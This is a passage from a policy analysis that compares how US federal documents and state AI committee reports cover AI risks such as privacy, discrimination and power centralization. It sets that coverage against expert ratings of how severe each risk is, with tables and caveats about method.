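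| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 26.1% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 25.0% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19.4% |
| Power centralization | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 4.8% |

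The figures for cyberattacks are uncertain because the study's appendix swaps the descriptions of cyberattacks and fraud. If the labels are wrong and the descriptions right, 160 documents mention cyberattacks and 62 cover them well. Either number is well above the one for discrimination.

Federal documents also mention disinformation and surveillance (130 documents) and dangerous AI capabilities (123) more often than discrimination. These documents therefore cover much more than harm to individuals, but the other dangers they cover are mainly ones that security agencies already handle. They largely leave out questions of who gains and who loses. Hung and colleagues think these questions are harder to agree on, and that gaps tend to appear where harm builds up slowly or nobody is clearly responsible. In 2021, Smuha described similar obstacles for people who want to sue over societal harm.

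The structural risk of "competitive dynamics", a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe AI, seems to be an exception. The study counts 251 documents that mention it, but depth is only 16.3 percent, and the known bias could matter here. A bill that urges America to stay ahead of China may show no concern that racing makes AI less safe, but a language model could still count it as mentioning this risk.

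Good coverage of a risk also doesn't mean that a document includes a means of enforcement. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 governance instruments, including the EU AI Act, on 29 risks from 0 to 3, where a 3 required a means of enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Only about 2 percent of the scores, or roughly 12 of 609, were 3s, and nearly all of those belonged to the EU AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The scores are one person's, but Franklin gives a plausible explanation for part of the gap, which is that no company will write binding provisions about its own market concentration.

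The federal counts also combine enacted laws with bills that never passed. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, by CSET's data team, covers only enacted law. It includes 147 documents from January 2020 to March 2025, about three quarters of them from annual defense laws. Security was the most common risk-related concept in these documents, followed by reliability and safety, so failed bills alone do not explain the emphasis on security. Most of the documents offered support, commissioned studies or brought people together, and very few set requirements for how AI systems must perform.

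These counts weight every document equally. A section on research fellowships in a law about flood forecasting counts as much as a major executive order, and a defense law with twenty sections on AI can count twenty times.

### Coverage and expert concern

Low coverage would be reasonable if power centralization were a minor risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the same 24 risks. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

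For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely each level was by 2030. If an expert gave the levels 10, 20, 30, 20 and 20 points, the risk's average severity would be 3.2. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something considered comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and companies add no new safeguards, along with their coverage in the federal documents.

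| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Federal breadth | Federal depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 18.0% | 32.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 36.7% | 16.3% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 16.4% | 42.9% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 13.3% | 27.5% |

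The severity scores are so close that their order means little. Coverage varies much more, with each of the other four risks appearing in at least four times as many federal documents as power centralization. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5 percent included power centralization, second only to cyberattacks and weapons at 26.8 percent. Even with practical, affordable safeguards, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from power centralization at 11 percent.

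A European panel gave a similar answer. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), 55 percent of the experts were especially concerned about concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, 46 percent about disinformation and 41 percent about algorithmic discrimination.

The probabilities are less reliable than the ranking. People who study AI risks may worry about them more than other experts do, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The catastrophic level also combines very different events, and a loss of $100 billion by 2030 is far easier to imagine than a million deaths. The 18 percent for power centralization is therefore not the chance of a global dictatorship. That category's full name also includes the "unfair distribution of benefits", so some experts may have been thinking mainly of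 inequality.

Hung and colleagues used the same panel to compare coverage with the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy. They rescaled each vulnerability rating from 1–5 to 0–1 and subtracted the share of documents on a risk that also mention the sector. For example, experts rated finance 5 (extremely vulnerable) for fraud, which rescales to (5 − 1) / 4 = 1. Only 20 percent of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Across all 24 risks, finance had the largest gap of any sector. The gaps are useful for ranking sectors, but they don't measure how much regulation is missing, because nobody expects every document on fraud to mention finance.

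The gap for finance also exists partly because of what AGORA collects. It leaves out most general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, including the capital requirements and stress tests that already protect banks. Competition law is missing for the same reason, which makes power centralization look more neglected than it is. But the omission explains less of the gap for power centralization, because competition law covers only part of that problem.

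### The missing comparison over time

A topic with a low count in 2026 may still have grown rapidly. Hung and colleagues report only the total for all six years, so their figures show how attention is spread but not whether the agenda has widened. Suppose the 684 federal documents were split into an earlier and a later half of 342 each. If 3 of the 21 documents on power centralization were in the earlier half and 18 in the later one, the share covering that topic would have risen from 0.9 to 5.3 percent. If the numbers were reversed, the share would have fallen by the same amount.

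The Emerging Technology Observatory mentions one change by year, in the amount of legislation rather than the kinds of risk. The defense law for fiscal year 2023 contained the largest share of AI-related documents, and the share did not rise steadily from year to year. A proper test would calculate breadth and depth for each risk in each year and allow for the archive's uneven coverage of different years.

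Both sets of results also predate the events of summer 2026, so they leave out the proposals that followed the break-in at Hugging Face, including the bill to ban superintelligence. The federal study ends in January, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative based its current results on the archive as of March 23.

There is little evidence from outside the United States, but it suggests the same pattern. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an analysis of African AI policy, finds that concentrated AI power, weaker democratic accountability and dependence on foreign infrastructure are less visible in policy debates than near-term harms. African governments have particular reason to worry about this dependence, since much of the technology they adopt comes from companies they cannot regulate.

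### Individual harm in state committee reports

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI before legislating, and analyzed the 18 that had published reports. Researchers read the reports themselves and counted any mention of a risk, however brief. The table converts their percentages into numbers of reports and adds the share of research papers that mention the same risk.

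| Risk | State reports, out of 18 | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 11 | 63% |
| Loss of privacy | 8 | 59% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 8 | 41% |
| Power centralization | 3 | 41% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3 | 57% |
| Loss of human agency | 1 | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 0 | 48% |

The research papers are a high standard for comparison because the researchers who compiled them chose ones that set out to list AI's risks. The order of risks in the state column is more informative. Discrimination comes first, as it did in the earliest debates about AI, and the dangers that dominated the 2023 statement on extinction are almost absent.

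Migineishvili and colleagues also concluded that the committees described harm as individual rather than systemic. When the committees discussed biased algorithms, for example, they focused on requiring risk assessments of the models and did not ask what to do when the underlying system, such as policing or housing, is itself unequal. A risk assessment of COMPAS could have found that its error rates differed for black and white defendants, but not why the two groups had different rates of new charges. The conclusion is based on a close reading, not a count, and eight committees did mention inequality or the quality of jobs.

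The choice of witnesses may have influenced what the committees discussed. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and only three from civic groups. Eleven of the 18 committees also wanted to promote economic growth, and across sectors the committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks.

The committees' reports were a poor guide to later state law. California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risk, which the committees had hardly discussed, and Colorado repealed its duty to prevent discrimination, the risk they had mentioned most.
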